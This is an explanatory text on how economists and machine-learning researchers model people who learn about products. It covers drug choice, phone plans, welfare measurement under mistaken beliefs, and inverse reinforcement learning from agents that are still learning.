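People also give some experiences more weight than others. In *Predictably Non-Bayesian*, Camacho, Donkers and Stremersch (2011) used data on asthma treatments to study how doctors learn about drug quality. They estimated that doctors gave 7 to 10 times as much weight to feedback from patients who had just switched treatment as to feedback from others. If one patient in ten has just switched, that patient's feedback gets 44% to 53% of the total weight instead of 10%. When that patient does unusually badly, the doctor will underrate the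 drug, and an analyst who assumes equal weights will infer that the doctor has an unexplained dislike of it. Camacho and colleagues conclude that firms could speed up the adoption of new treatments by reducing this imbalance.

Another odd feature of the standard model is that a shock never makes anyone less certain. In the running example, a first box of B that scores −4 reduces perception variance from 1 to 0.67, just as a box that scores 2 does. Zhao, Zhao and Helsen (2011) relaxed this by letting shoppers learn how reliable their experiences are. Ching and colleagues report that, on scanner data covering the June 1996 product-harm crisis at Kraft's peanut butter business in Australia, this model fitted better than one in which shoppers know the signal variance.

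Suppose a household has used ten good boxes of B and perceives its quality as 1.75, with a perception variance of 0.17. Bad news then persuades it that the signal variance of a box is 8, not 2. Before the household counts the news as evidence about average quality, its ten good boxes have already become much weaker evidence, so perceived quality falls to 1.33 and perception variance rises to 0.44. A model with a fixed signal variance would have to explain the lost sales in some other way, such as an implausibly bad signal or a sudden change of taste.

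### Simple rules for exploring

A learning model also has to say how people decide what to try, and several rules simpler than full planning fit purchases well.

Lin and colleagues fitted an index rule to diaper purchases. The rule scores each brand by its Whittle index, the guaranteed payoff that would leave the shopper indifferent between accepting that payoff and trying the brand. For a risk-neutral shopper without taste shocks or discounting, B's index is 0.66 when one purchase will follow the current one, and it rises with the number of later purchases.

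Tehrani and Ching's rule, published in 2024 in *A Heuristic Approach to Explore*, needs even less calculation. Its bonus is the *value of perfect information*, which is how much knowing a brand's true quality for certain would be worth for a single choice. The newcomer to B thinks there is a 31% chance that B is better than A. Averaged over all the possibilities, finding out B's true quality would be worth 0.20. Adding this to B's perceived quality raises the chance of buying B from 38% to about 42%.

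Ching and colleagues point out that this rule assumes one trial removes all uncertainty about B. A real box gives only a noisy signal and adds just 0.06 to the value of the next purchase, though the analyst can correct for that by including the signal variance in the formula. The bonus also does not depend on how many purchases remain. Over nine purchases, the information in a single box is worth 0.56, so the rule can make people explore too little as well as too much.

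According to Ching and colleagues, this rule also explains brand choice in the diaper market well. But in new conditions its predictions could differ considerably from those of a full planning model. If the maker of B announced that it would stop selling B next week, a planner would stop experimenting, while a shopper who kept adding the value of perfect information would keep experimenting as before.

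Ching and colleagues doubt that shoppers keep using a heuristic once the conditions that made it useful change. For example, if shops usually discount diapers on Fridays, "buy diapers on Friday" is a good rule, but shoppers will presumably drop it when shops start choosing the day at random.

People also differ in the rules they use. Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004) let participants practise a game that required planning, then paid them to play it. Some played close to optimally, while others followed simple rules, several of which were less accurate. Even people with long experience may not have explored enough. When a strike closed parts of the London Underground in February 2014, some commuters had to find new routes. Most went back to their old route afterwards, but a small percentage didn't, which suggests that these commuters hadn't found their best route until the strike forced them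 to look.

### Three airlines and ten routes

The experiment by Khosravi and colleagues tests learning rules more directly than purchase data can, because the researchers know what participants want and what they have seen. Each of the 305 participants chose among three fictitious airlines for ten flights on each of ten routes, and learned after each choice whether the flight was on time. The researchers paid them a participation fee plus half a cent for every chosen flight that arrived on time.

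Each airline's punctuality varied by route around its own average. The averages were 20%, 50% and 80% in two of the four versions of the task, and 40%, 60% and 80% in the others. The standard deviation across routes was 14 percentage points in half the versions and 20 in the rest. Participants knew that punctuality could change between routes, but not by how much, so they had to judge how far their experience on one route applied to the next.

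Participants carried over some of what they had learned on earlier routes. In the easiest version, with widely spaced averages and little variation, they picked the best airline on 0.29 more flights with each new route, or about 2.6 more out of ten on the last route than on the first. They improved more slowly when the averages were closer together. Earlier routes also influenced their first choice on a new route, which they made before seeing any flights on it. In the easiest version, the odds of starting with an airline were 2.3 times as high if it had the best record on earlier routes.

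An analyst who assumed that people start each route afresh would misread those opening choices. In a logit model, odds of 2.3 to 1 correspond to a utility difference of 0.85. Having assumed no difference in beliefs, the analyst would have to attribute this to a liking for the airline. But the airlines were fictitious, and participants had no reason other than money to care which one they flew.

Khosravi and colleagues compared three kinds of models for what happens between routes. In all of them, people update as Bayesians within a route and plan over its ten flights.

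- With *no transfer*, people begin every route knowing nothing about the airlines.
- With *full integration*, they consider 125 hypotheses about the three airlines' averages, reweight them by Bayes' rule after each route, and use all 125 when planning the next.
- In the *sampling* models, they reweight the hypotheses in the same way but draw only a few before each route, and plan as if nothing else were possible. With a single draw, they treat one hypothesis as the truth.

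Suppose a traveller's past flights imply a 70% chance that Ascend is the better of two airlines and a 30% chance that Summit is. With full integration, the traveller would normally start every such route with Ascend, whereas with a single draw they would start with Summit about 30% of the time. Each model also includes some purely random choices, and the researchers tried twenty levels of this noise.

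The table gives the best result for each model in the easiest version, where 76 people made 7,600 choices. The last column, calculated from the log-likelihoods, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people made. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Average probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | −5,718 | 47% |
| No transfer | −6,062 | 45% |
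| Full integration | −6,208 | 44% |

The single-draw model's lead of 345 log-likelihood points is very strong evidence that it describes these people better than the no-transfer model, but spread over so many choices, it is a modest improvement in predicting any one of them. Fit got worse as the number of draws rose from one to ten, and the models closest to full integration needed more random noise to resemble people at all.

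The single-draw model also fitted behaviour best in the other three versions of the task, and when the researchers assumed that people planned only two or five flights ahead. It still fitted best with a softmax choice rule, but full integration then often fitted better than no transfer, so the ranking of those two models depends on how the analyst models noise. The single-draw model also better predicted the behaviour of people left out of the estimation, and behaviour on routes 6 to 10 after the researchers had set the noise using routes 1 to 5. The typical participant followed this pattern, but a fair number did not.

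To check whether people simply got better at the task, Khosravi and colleagues also let random choices become rarer from route to route in a model with no transfer. The single-draw model still predicted better, by 2.4 to 3.6 log-likelihood points per person. The kind of transfer also mattered, since a model that pooled all past flights with an airline, as if every route were the same, fitted worse than a model with no transfer.

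This is good evidence that people carry some, but not all, of what they learn from one setting to the next, but weaker evidence that they do so by drawing a single hypothesis. A person who followed the winning model would still have to reweight 125 hypotheses perfectly and plan ten flights ahead, so the model doesn't seem to describe someone saving mental effort. The random draw also adds variation between routes that lasts for the whole route, whereas the no-transfer and full-integration models have only flight-by-flight noise. Another source of lasting variation, such as a whim about which airline to start with, might therefore explain part of the winning model's advantage.

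The full-integration model also falls short of ideal Bayesian learning. In the estimated models, when a new route begins, people's beliefs about the airline's average get only as much weight as one flight. The true variation between routes would have justified a weight of roughly three to twelve flights. A model of a Bayesian who also learned how much routes vary would predict different behaviour, and might fit the data better or worse.

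The choice of model matters to a firm entering a new market. If consumers integrate over all hypotheses, those with the same history hold the same moderate opinion of the firm, and a small price cut might win all of them or none. If each consumer draws one hypothesis, some start out enthusiastic and others dismissive, so demand rises more gradually as the price falls.

### Estimating the rule itself

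Comparing models shows which candidate is best, but the right rule may not be among those compared. In *Nonparametric Learning Rules from Bandit Experiments* (2013), Yingyao Hu, Yutaka Kayaba and Matthew Shum estimated people's learning rule without assuming that it was Bayesian updating or any other formula. They used data from a bandit experiment, in which participants choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, and treated the participants' eye movements as extra evidence about their beliefs.

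Even in a laboratory, choices alone are not enough to identify the learning rule. Someone who abandons an option after one bad result may have changed their beliefs a lot, or may have high choice precision, meaning that even a small change in belief can switch their choice. Eye movements can help separate these explanations if where people look is related to what they believe. Supermarket data record neither eye movements nor the outcomes consumers experienced, so for now laboratory results are most useful for supermarket studies as a source of learning rules to try.

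### Checks for an analyst

The easiest check, which needs no new data, is to simulate purchases by people who forget or over-react, fit the Bayesian model to those purchases, and measure how far the estimated preferences are from the true ones. For the forgetful household at the start of this section, the estimated weight on quality was 0.57, and the true weight was 1. If errors of that size wouldn't change the decision that depends on the estimates, the analyst can keep the assumed learning rule.

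If they would, the analyst can add a parameter for forgetting and re-estimate the model. Whether the estimated preferences change matters more than whether the fit improves. The analyst can also check whether the order of events affects choices. Suppose the households in two groups have each used three boxes of B, which scored 0, 3 and 3, in that order, in the first group and 3, 3 and 0 in the second. If the households were Bayesian, both groups would buy B 60% of the time. With the forgetting described above, the first group would buy it 61% of the time and the second 55%, and the analyst would need about 1,100 households in each group to detect the difference reliably.

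Scanner data record dates but not the scores. In the standard model, the timing of past uses and advertisements doesn't matter, so if timing affects what households buy, the assumed learning rule may be wrong. The timing of advertisements is a better test than the timing of use, because a household that hasn't used B lately may have stopped after a bad box.

The analyst should also predict choices not used in the estimation, as Khosravi and colleagues did, ideally including some made under new conditions. Ching and colleagues argue that no model will hold under every change, and that the best anyone can do is build confidence in a model by testing it across a range of policies.

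When two learning rules fit about equally well but imply different preferences, an experiment may show which is right. If the forgetful household really puts a weight of only 0.57 on quality, it will keep buying B 64% of the time even after being reminded how well B has performed. If it has instead forgotten B's performance, a full reminder should raise that share to 73%. Sending the reminder to a random half of about 800 such households would usually be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

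## Measuring welfare when choices rest on mistaken beliefs

If a reminder of how well brand B performs raises a forgetful household's chance of buying it from 64% to 73%, the household is presumably better off. The usual method of measuring welfare would put the gain at 0.29 per purchase, on a scale where B is worth 2, but the true gain is 0.02. The usual method is based on people's choices, which depend on what they expect to get, and before the reminder this household expects too little from B.

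### What the demand curve measures

The method goes back to Jules Dupuit in 1844, as McFadden (2017) recounts in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*. Someone who would pay up to 3 to cross a bridge but pays a toll of 1 gains 2. The sum of these gains over everyone who crosses is the area under the demand curve and above the price, which economists call *consumer surplus*.

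In the running example, suppose one unit of utility is worth a dollar. The area under the uninformed shoppers' demand curve for B, from its current price up to the price at which nobody buys it, is ln(e¹ + e^0.5) − 1, or 0.47. The logarithm is the utility a shopper expects from the better of the two brands, apart from a constant that cancels in comparisons, and 1 is the utility from A alone. An analyst would conclude that having B in the shop is worth 47 cents per purchase. It is worth $1.04, because the 38% of shoppers who buy B get $1.50 more value than they expected, which adds an average of 57 cents per purchase.

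The area can also have the wrong sign. If shoppers believed B was worth 2 when it was worth nothing, the area would be 1.31, but they would be 0.15 better off if the shop stopped selling B.

Ching and colleagues say that learning models "play havoc with traditional welfare analysis" because the demand curve depends on what people know as well as on what they like. An advertisement can shift the curve without changing what the product does for anyone. Forward-looking shoppers also buy a product partly for what they will learn about it. An analyst who adds up the areas under the demand curve for successive purchases will count the benefit of that information twice, once when shoppers anticipate it and again when it leads them to better choices.

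### Expected and experienced utility

McFadden distinguishes *decision utility*, which people maximise when they choose, from *experienced utility*, which they get from what they chose. Leggett (2002), in *Environmental Valuation with Imperfect Information*, applied this distinction to people who misjudge the environmental quality of places they could visit. They choose where to go based on perceived quality, but how much they benefit depends on actual quality. Train (2015), in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ*, gives a general guide to calculating welfare when expectations and experience differ, which McFadden's paper builds on.

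The correction takes only a few steps to derive. Let b_j be the value a shopper believes option j has, t_j its true value and P_j the probability of choosing it given those beliefs. A shopper who buys B expects b_B plus that day's taste shock, and gets t_B plus the same shock. Experienced utility therefore differs from expected utility by t_B − b_B whenever the shopper buys B. Averaging over all the options gives

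experienced utility = (1/λ) × ln[Σ exp(λb_j)] + Σ P_j × (t_j − b_j)

The first term is the usual measure, and the second corrects it. In the running example the correction is 0.38 × 1.5, or 0.57. The table also shows the reverse mistake, where shoppers think B is worth 2 but it is really worth 0.5.

| Utility per purchase | B underrated | B overrated |
|---|---|---|
| What shoppers expect | 1.47 | 2.31 |
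| What they experience | 2.04 | 1.22 |
| What they would experience if informed | 2.31 | 1.47 |
| Cost of the mistake | 0.27 | 0.26 |

An analyst using the uncorrected measure would value informing the shoppers who underrate B at 0.84 each (2.31 − 1.47), about three times the true average gain of 0.27. Most of these shoppers gain nothing from the information, because 38% buy B anyway and already get its full value, and another 27% would buy A even if they knew the truth. The remaining 35% switch to B and gain an average of 0.77 each.

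The welfare loss from a mistaken belief shrinks quickly as people learn. After ten boxes that average 2, the shopper still underrates B by 0.25 but loses less than 0.01 per purchase, because the error changes few choices, and only between brands the shopper values almost equally. People can therefore choose well with beliefs that are still wrong enough to bias an analyst's estimates.

These figures assume that the taste shocks are real preferences, so a shopper who picks A on a whim enjoys satisfying that whim. McFadden lists whims among the possible reasons why decision and experienced utility differ. If the shocks affect choices but not enjoyment, the welfare loss from ignorance is 0.35 instead of 0.27, and even informed shoppers are worse off whenever a whim leads them to choose A. We can't tell from purchases alone which interpretation is right.

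McFadden argues that decision utility may be a better standard than experienced utility for people who understand the risks and can insure against them, since compensating them for bad outcomes could encourage carelessness. The case for using experienced utility is stronger for people who are poorly informed. McFadden also warns that economists have no accepted general theory for people whose tastes change between choosing and experiencing. The formula deals with mistakes about products and assumes that tastes stay the same.

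### A broken promise or missing information

Even when beliefs and tastes are known, the size of a loss depends on what the analyst compares the outcome with. Shoppers who overrate B get 1.10 less per purchase than they expected. Knowing the truth would have gained them only 0.26, because the product they imagined was never available. The first figure is appropriate if the seller had to deliver what it promised, and the second if it only had to describe the product honestly.

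McFadden presents a hypothetical case of this kind that Train worked out for video streaming. In a survey experiment, 260 people chose among services that differed in price, content and use of personal data. On average, people would pay $2.71 a month to stop a service from sharing their personal and viewing data, though about a third liked the sharing because it brought them targeted marketing. Train then supposed that Hulu, chosen arbitrarily, had secretly shared its subscribers' data.

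If the sharing itself was wrong, the loss is the difference between what subscribers expected and what they got, or $22.9 million a month. This is $3.81 per subscriber, more than the average of $2.71 over everyone, because the people who chose that service tended to dislike sharing more than others did. The analyst therefore has to average the mistake over only the people who chose the option.

If the only wrong was keeping the sharing secret, the loss is $16.5 million. Subscribers who would have stayed anyway lose nothing by this standard, but people who like sharing and would have joined had they known account for $3.5 million of this loss. The $22.9 million is net of the gains to subscribers who liked the sharing. Those who disliked it lost $30.4 million, which is what compensating them would cost if the company could not collect from those who gained.

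### Finding the right ulcer drug

People can lose from ignorance even when their beliefs are right on average. Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, studied 98,634 prescriptions for anti-ulcer drugs given to 34,972 patients in Rome between 1990 and 1992. The same drug suits some patients better than others, and neither doctor nor patient knows in advance which drug will work best.

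Patients in the model learn about both a drug's *symptomatic* effect, which is how much better or worse it makes them feel while they take it, and its *curative* effect, which is how much it changes their chance of recovery. Crawford and Shum separate the two by assuming that symptomatic effects influence only utility and curative effects influence only recovery. The analyst can then estimate symptomatic effects mainly from drug choices and curative effects mainly from the length of treatment. The analyst doesn't see the doctor's initial diagnosis, so the model sorts patients into four hidden types that differ in how ill they are and which drugs tend to suit them.

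Patients learn about symptoms quickly. For a patient with a mild condition who takes ranitidine, the market leader, one prescription cuts perception variance from 2.48 to 0.70. Patients are risk-averse, and such a patient would value this reduction as much as a cut of about 950 lire (73 US cents) in the price of a daily dose.

Crawford and Shum simulated treatment for 5,000 hypothetical patients to measure how much uncertainty reduces patients' welfare. In one simulation, patients know from the start how well each drug suits them. In another, they must stay on the first drug they try, and in a third, the doctor cannot tell the four patient types apart. Utility is negative because the model sets the utility of being cured to zero.

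| Simulation | Average discounted utility | Prescriptions per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated behaviour | −28.7 | 4.8 |
| Complete information | −26.4 | 8.8 |
| No switching after the first drug | −30.6 | 4.8 |
| No diagnosis of type | −31.9 | 6.9 |

Crawford and Shum conclude that learning brings patients quite close to the best they could do with complete information, and the remaining loss is only about 8% of average utility. But moving from no switching to complete information would raise average utility by 4.2, and learning achieves only 1.9 of that, or 45%. The article also gives the no-switching figure as −30.1 in one place, which would lower the share to 38%. Losing diagnosis would reduce average utility by 3.2, which is more than either the gain from learning or the remaining loss.

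Ranitidine's share falls from 60% to 22% in the simulation with complete information. Much of its lead therefore comes from patients' reluctance to leave a drug they know, and an analyst who used market share to measure how well it suits people would greatly overrate it. The average treatment also gets longer, although patients are better off. Crawford and Shum attribute the increase to a few very long simulated treatments, and the median cost of treatment falls.

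The estimate of risk aversion depends on an assumption about beliefs. Patients are much more likely to choose a drug after trying it than before. Like Erdem and Keane, Crawford and Shum assume that expectations are right on average, except for a drug that was new at the time, so in their model risk aversion has to explain the difference.

In the running example, a newcomer's chance of buying B rises from 38% to 50% after one box because B is better than expected. An analyst who wrongly assumed that shoppers' expectations were correct would attribute the rise to caution. With the utility function that has no peak, the analyst would estimate r at 3, although these shoppers are risk-neutral and r is 0. The analyst might then recommend a guarantee to reassure shoppers about the risk, when they need to be told that B is better than they expect.

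The study also assumes that doctors choose what is best for their patients, and that patients who stop getting prescriptions have recovered. A patient who stopped taking the drug because it made them feel ill would be counted as recovered.

### HIV patients who leave a trial

Chan and Hamilton's study of HIV patients makes the opposite assumption, that patients who left preferred to be without the treatment. Decisions to stay or leave therefore show how patients weighed side effects against the benefit to their immune systems. Chan and Hamilton found that the drug AZT gave many patients the highest utility because its side effects were mild, even though it did the least for their immune systems.

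But patients in a trial notice side effects sooner than they learn whether their treatment works, and they may not know which treatment they are getting. Suppose the medical benefit of treatment X is worth 3 to patients, that of treatment Y is worth 2, and leaving the trial is worth 0. Y has no side effects and 12% of its patients leave, while X has some and 20% leave. The log odds of staying are then 2.0 for Y and 1.4 for X.

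If patients know how well both treatments work, the side effects of X must lower its value to them by 3 − 1.4, or 1.6, and Y is the better treatment for them. If they think X works only as well as Y, the side effects lower its value by just 0.6. X is then actually worth 3 − 0.6, or 2.4, and is the better treatment, even though more people abandon it. The same departures therefore support opposite medical advice, depending on what patients believed when they left. Chan and Hamilton's model includes learning as well as side effects, so the accuracy of its ranking depends on how accurately it describes what patients knew.

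### Customers on the wrong plan

An analyst with a customer's telephone bills can calculate which plan would have been cheapest, but the bills don't show why the customer chose a different one. Customers choose a plan before they know how much they will call, so one who overpays may have misjudged their usage. They may also like the plan for other reasons or find it a nuisance to change.

Suppose customers use 100 minutes in half the months and 500 in the other half. A small plan costs $30 for 300 minutes and 25 cents for each extra minute, so its average bill is $55. A large plan costs $45 for 500 minutes. Customers know their average is 300 minutes but ignore the variation, so they expect the small plan to cost $30. If choice precision is 0.1 per dollar, 82% of them choose the small plan.

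Most customers choose the small plan, thinking it is $15 a month cheaper, when it actually costs them $10 a month more. An analyst who assumes that they know their own usage can fit these choices only by supposing that something else about the small plan is worth $25 a month to them, which is exactly the size of their mistake.

The invented preference distorts the analyst's advice. If a regulator asked about banning the small plan, the analyst would predict that customers would lose $17 a month, whereas they would gain $3.40 by the formula for experienced utility.

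If the customers were already on the small plan, the analyst might call the $25 a switching cost instead. Goettler and Clay's switching cost of $208 a month is similar, since it depends on the assumption that customers reconsidered their plan every period.

Other evidence casts doubt on such large switching costs as a general explanation. *Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan?* (Miravete, 2003) studied local telephone customers in Kentucky whose company had introduced a choice of tariffs. Customers who had picked the wrong tariff tended to switch, although this saved them only a few dollars a month. Their service was different from the one Goettler and Clay studied, and the new choice of tariffs may have drawn their attention to the decision. Still, people who switch to save a few dollars are unlikely to find switching very costly.

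Customers can learn about their usage from their bills. Iyengar, Ansari and Gupta (2007), in *A Model of Consumer Learning for Service Quality and Usage*, modelled mobile-phone customers who learn about the quality of the service and how much they call. In their simulations, learning reduced the number of minutes customers paid for but did not use, and raised the average customer's lifetime value to the company by about 35%, or $75, mainly by changing how many customers stayed. Iyengar and colleagues call this a win for both customers and the company, but unused minutes are a poor measure of customers' welfare. In the example above, the large plan leaves 400 minutes unused in a quiet month, against 200 for the small one, but is still better on average because it avoids a $50 charge in a busy month.

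Health insurance raises the same problem. McFadden describes a model in which a plan with premium p, under which the customer pays a share c of medical costs, has the value

−p − μc − ½·r·s²·c²

Here μ and s² are the mean and variance the customer expects medical costs to have, and r is risk aversion. McFadden proposes using customers' choices of plan to estimate what medical costs they expect, comparing these expectations with their actual costs, and calculating how much their mistakes cost them. But r and s² appear in this formula only as a product, so an analyst cannot separate them using choices among plans without further information. If customers think the variance is half what it is, an analyst who assumes they know the true variance will estimate their risk aversion at half its true value. The analyst will then conclude that customers have little insurance because they don't mind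 risk, and will find no loss to correct. Asking customers how much they expect their costs to vary could reveal the mistake.

Grubb and Osborne allowed for such mistakes in *Cellular Service Demand*, their 2015 study of mobile-phone customers. They estimated that the average customer underestimated both how much they would call and how much their calling would vary, and that these errors cost them $42 a year at existing prices. American phone companies had agreed to alert customers who used up their allowance. Although the alerts should help people with these biases, the model predicted that companies would respond by raising their monthly fees, leaving the average customer $33 a year worse off.

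The gain of 0.27 from informing shoppers about B likewise depends on B's price staying the same. If the maker raised the price by about 0.40 in response to the higher demand, the whole gain would disappear.

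## Recovering rewards from an agent that is still learning

Machine-learning researchers also try to infer people's goals from their behavior, often so that a computer can pursue those goals for them. A program can learn a task by trial and error if engineers reward it for good results. But Rawat and Rust note that the reward is easy to write down for chess and hard for scrambling an egg. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inferring the reward from the behavior of people who already do the task well, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning.

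Researchers usually describe the task with the model of states, actions and rewards introduced earlier, which is called a *Markov decision process* because the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the reward is known and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, whereas the goal of inverse reinforcement learning is to infer the reward from observed states and actions. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

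### Two explanations of the same formula

The best policy in a Markov decision process normally picks a single action in each state, so it cannot explain why people in the same state act differently. Economists solve this problem with the logit model, which adds taste shocks that the chooser sees but the analyst doesn't.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula by another route in 2010. Many policies can match a demonstrator's average behaviour, and they chose the most random of these because it assumes the least beyond the data. Their measure of randomness is *entropy*, H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is zero when one action is certain. The result is the same as if the demonstrator received a bonus for being unpredictable and maximised, in each state,

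Σ p(a)·V(s, a) + H/λ

where V(s, a) is the long-run value of action a. At the maximum, V(s, a) − (ln p(a) + 1)/λ must be the same for every action, since otherwise the demonstrator could gain by moving some probability from one action to another. So p(a) is proportional to exp(λV(s, a)), which is the softmax rule. Substituting it back gives the state a value of (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λV(s, a)), exactly what economists get by averaging over taste shocks with a mean of zero. Kang proves that the same reward and discount factor therefore produce the same choices in both models, so no record of states and actions can show which is right.

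In the running example with λ = 1, an informed shopper buys B 73% of the time and gets an average of 1.73 per purchase from the brands themselves, out of a total value of 2.31. Economists attribute the other 0.58 to the shopper picking whichever brand suits the day's mood, while in the machine-learning model it is the bonus for randomness. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices. They mention a more natural interpretation by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the cost of learning about the options. But that model covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would mean adding people's changing beliefs to the state, as learning models do.

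An early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, from 2007, instead treats the randomness as error. The interpretation matters if a program shops on someone's behalf. Suppose the program always buys B, which gives the shopper 2 per purchase. If the shopper's earlier purchases of A reflected real changes of mood, the shopper used to get 2.31 per purchase and has lost 0.31. If they were mistakes, the shopper used to get 1.73 and has gained 0.27.

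### Watching someone improve

All these methods normally assume that the demonstrator has finished learning and follows one policy throughout. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. The observer watches a series of policies, each assumed to be better than the last, and looks for a reward that would explain the improvement. In simulated tasks, a program trained on the recovered reward could outperform the observed learner.

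People don't always improve steadily, however. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that the learner changes its policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest:

new θ = old θ + α × gradient of expected reward

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and α for the learning rate. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the gradient is linear in the same weights, and the observer can estimate them by regression.

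Suppose θ is a shopper's log odds of buying B. At θ = −0.5, the shopper buys B 38% of the time, and the gradient is 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.235, times B's true advantage over A. If the learning rate α is 1 and θ rises to −0.265, the advantage must be 1. The observer can then tell that B is better, even though the shopper still buys it only 43% of the time. But an advantage of 0.5 with α = 2 would produce the same change. Ramponi and colleagues estimate the learning rates along with the reward, and rescale the reward weights before comparing them with the true ones.

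The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid with five kinds of area, using four learning algorithms. It recovered the reward weights even when the learner wasn't following a gradient. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed for the gradient learner and needed more steps for two of the others. The new method also found a usable reward in both of two simulated robot tasks, while Jacq's method failed in one. However, the researchers left out the first ten learning steps in these tasks because those steps were too noisy.

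Watching a learner can also show what to avoid. Ramponi and colleagues describe a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would never enter. But their method needs many observations of each policy before the learner changes it. A household's opinion of a detergent can change with every box, so the observer may see only one purchase before the opinion changes again.

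### Helping someone who is learning

An observer who can intervene can do more. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a problem in which a person repeatedly asks for one of several options. A robot sees each request and decides which option the person gets, but only the person finds out how good it was.

If the person already knows which option is best and asks for it most often, the robot can supply whatever the person has requested most, and its expected total loss stays finite however long this goes on. If the person is still learning, the same robot may never find the best option. Suppose the shopper in the running example has no taste shocks and always asks for the brand that looks better. The shopper asks for A, the robot supplies A, and neither ever learns anything about B.

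A robot that knows the shopper is still learning can send a box of B now and then. After two boxes that score 2, the shopper estimates B's quality at 1.25 and starts asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that this approach works for anyone who most often requests the option with the best average so far. The robot has to keep supplying every option, but can do so less and less often.

Someone who learns badly may be easier to help than someone who learns well. Suppose detergent A removes a stain 50% of the time and detergent B 80%. A shopper who stays with a brand after a success and switches after a failure will buy B only 71% of the time in the long run. Now suppose a robot buys the detergent and sees which brand the shopper requests, but not the results. Each request reveals whether the last box worked, so the robot can choose as well as if it had seen every result. A more careful shopper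 would not switch after one bad box, so the robot would learn less from each request. The robot also has to know which rule the shopper follows, since someone who switches brands for variety would mislead it.

### When a learner reveals more than an expert

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that an observer can sometimes learn more about preferences from someone who is still learning a task than from someone who already knows it. In the paper's simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and another a banana, but with probability ε the person gets the other fruit. The observer sees each action and its result and tries to infer which fruit the person prefers.

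Suppose λ = 1 and the preferred fruit is worth 1 more than the other. An informed apple-lover takes the apple action 73% of the time if ε is 0, 55% if it is 0.4, and 50% if it is 0.5. At 0.5 the action doesn't affect which fruit the agent gets, so an informed agent's choices reveal nothing about which fruit it prefers. A learner doesn't know this, so its reactions to chance outcomes reveal its preference. After taking an action and getting an apple, an apple-lover becomes more likely to repeat the action and a banana-lover becomes less likely to, whatever ε is.

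Observing a learner can also resolve the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. In the club example, a liking for B and a liking for membership explain an informed shopper's purchases equally well. But a shopper who learns by trial and error will react differently to buying B for the first time, because the purchase yields a reward of 2 if the shopper likes B and 1.1 if the shopper likes membership. Giles and Chan built an environment with four possible rewards that all lead an informed demonstrator to behave identically. After watching that demonstrator, the observer still assigned each reward its initial 25% probability, but watching a learner with λ = 5 made it almost certain of the correct reward within 500 attempts.

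A learner is not always more informative than an informed demonstrator. In a five-by-five grid where moves did not always go as intended, the learner was more informative at λ = 2 and the informed demonstrator at λ = 10. In randomly generated environments, the observer learned less from each attempt by a learner than from each attempt by an informed demonstrator, but more from all the attempts together. An informed demonstrator faces the same problem with the same knowledge every time, whereas a learner reacts to many different experiences.

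The observer also has to know that it is watching a learner. The grid had 25 possible rewards, so the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. When it wrongly assumed that the learner was already informed, that probability had barely risen after 181 attempts. Errors in the details of the learning rule mattered less, and in many cases the observer still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Inference that assumed an informed learner improved as the learner approached its final policy, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. All these results come from simulations in which the observer knew λ and, unlike an analyst with scanner data, saw the outcomes.

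### What an observer can infer from low regret

These methods rely on fairly specific assumptions about how people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions. The observer sees every action but none of the rewards, and cannot intervene.

They begin by assuming only that the learner does well in the long run. A learner's *regret* is what it has lost by not always taking the best action:

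regret after T choices = T × R(best action) − sum of the rewards received

A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per choice shrinks to zero as T grows. In the running example, each purchase of A adds 1 to regret, so the shopper is a no-regret learner if A's share of purchases shrinks to zero.

To find such a learner's best action, the observer can guess at each step that the learner's last action has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. Acting on this guess means repeating the learner's previous action. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's. When there are several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and its total regret is at most the learner's plus the number of states.

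But no method is guaranteed to find out how much the other actions are worth. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner who always takes the same action, such as a shopper who always buys B. The rewards from A and B might be 0 and 1, or both might be ½, and the shopper has no regret in either case. These two pairs of rewards are about 0.71 apart, so any guess the observer makes will be at least 0.35 away from one of them. More data cannot help, because every further purchase will also be of B.

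The difference matters when conditions change. If B's price rises by an amount worth 0.5 to the shopper, the shopper should stay with B in the first case and switch to A in the second. An assistant told only the shopper's favourite brand could not determine which to buy.

Even finding the favourite brand depends on the learner eventually choosing correctly. A shopper who gives up on B after one unlucky box loses 1 on every later purchase, so this shopper is not a no-regret learner, and an observer that copied the shopper would buy A forever. An informed shopper with λ = 1 still buys A 27% of the time, and is not a no-regret learner either if regret counts only each brand's average reward.

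### Learners whose softmax choices converge on the truth

Regular purchases of A are useful to an observer, because they show how close A is to B. So Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a learner who always chooses by softmax, with a λ that the observer knows. (They write it as β.) At step t the learner acts on estimates R̂ₜ of the rewards. These can start out wrong, but they must improve quickly enough that the total error,

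Σ maxₐ |R̂ₜ(a) − R(a)|

stays below some function f(T) that grows more slowly than T. They analyse rewards that are the same every time and leave noisy ones for future work. But a Bayesian shopper whose boxes vary would typically meet the same condition. With λ = 1 this shopper never stops buying B altogether, and the error in perceived quality shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of boxes, so the total error grows roughly like √T.

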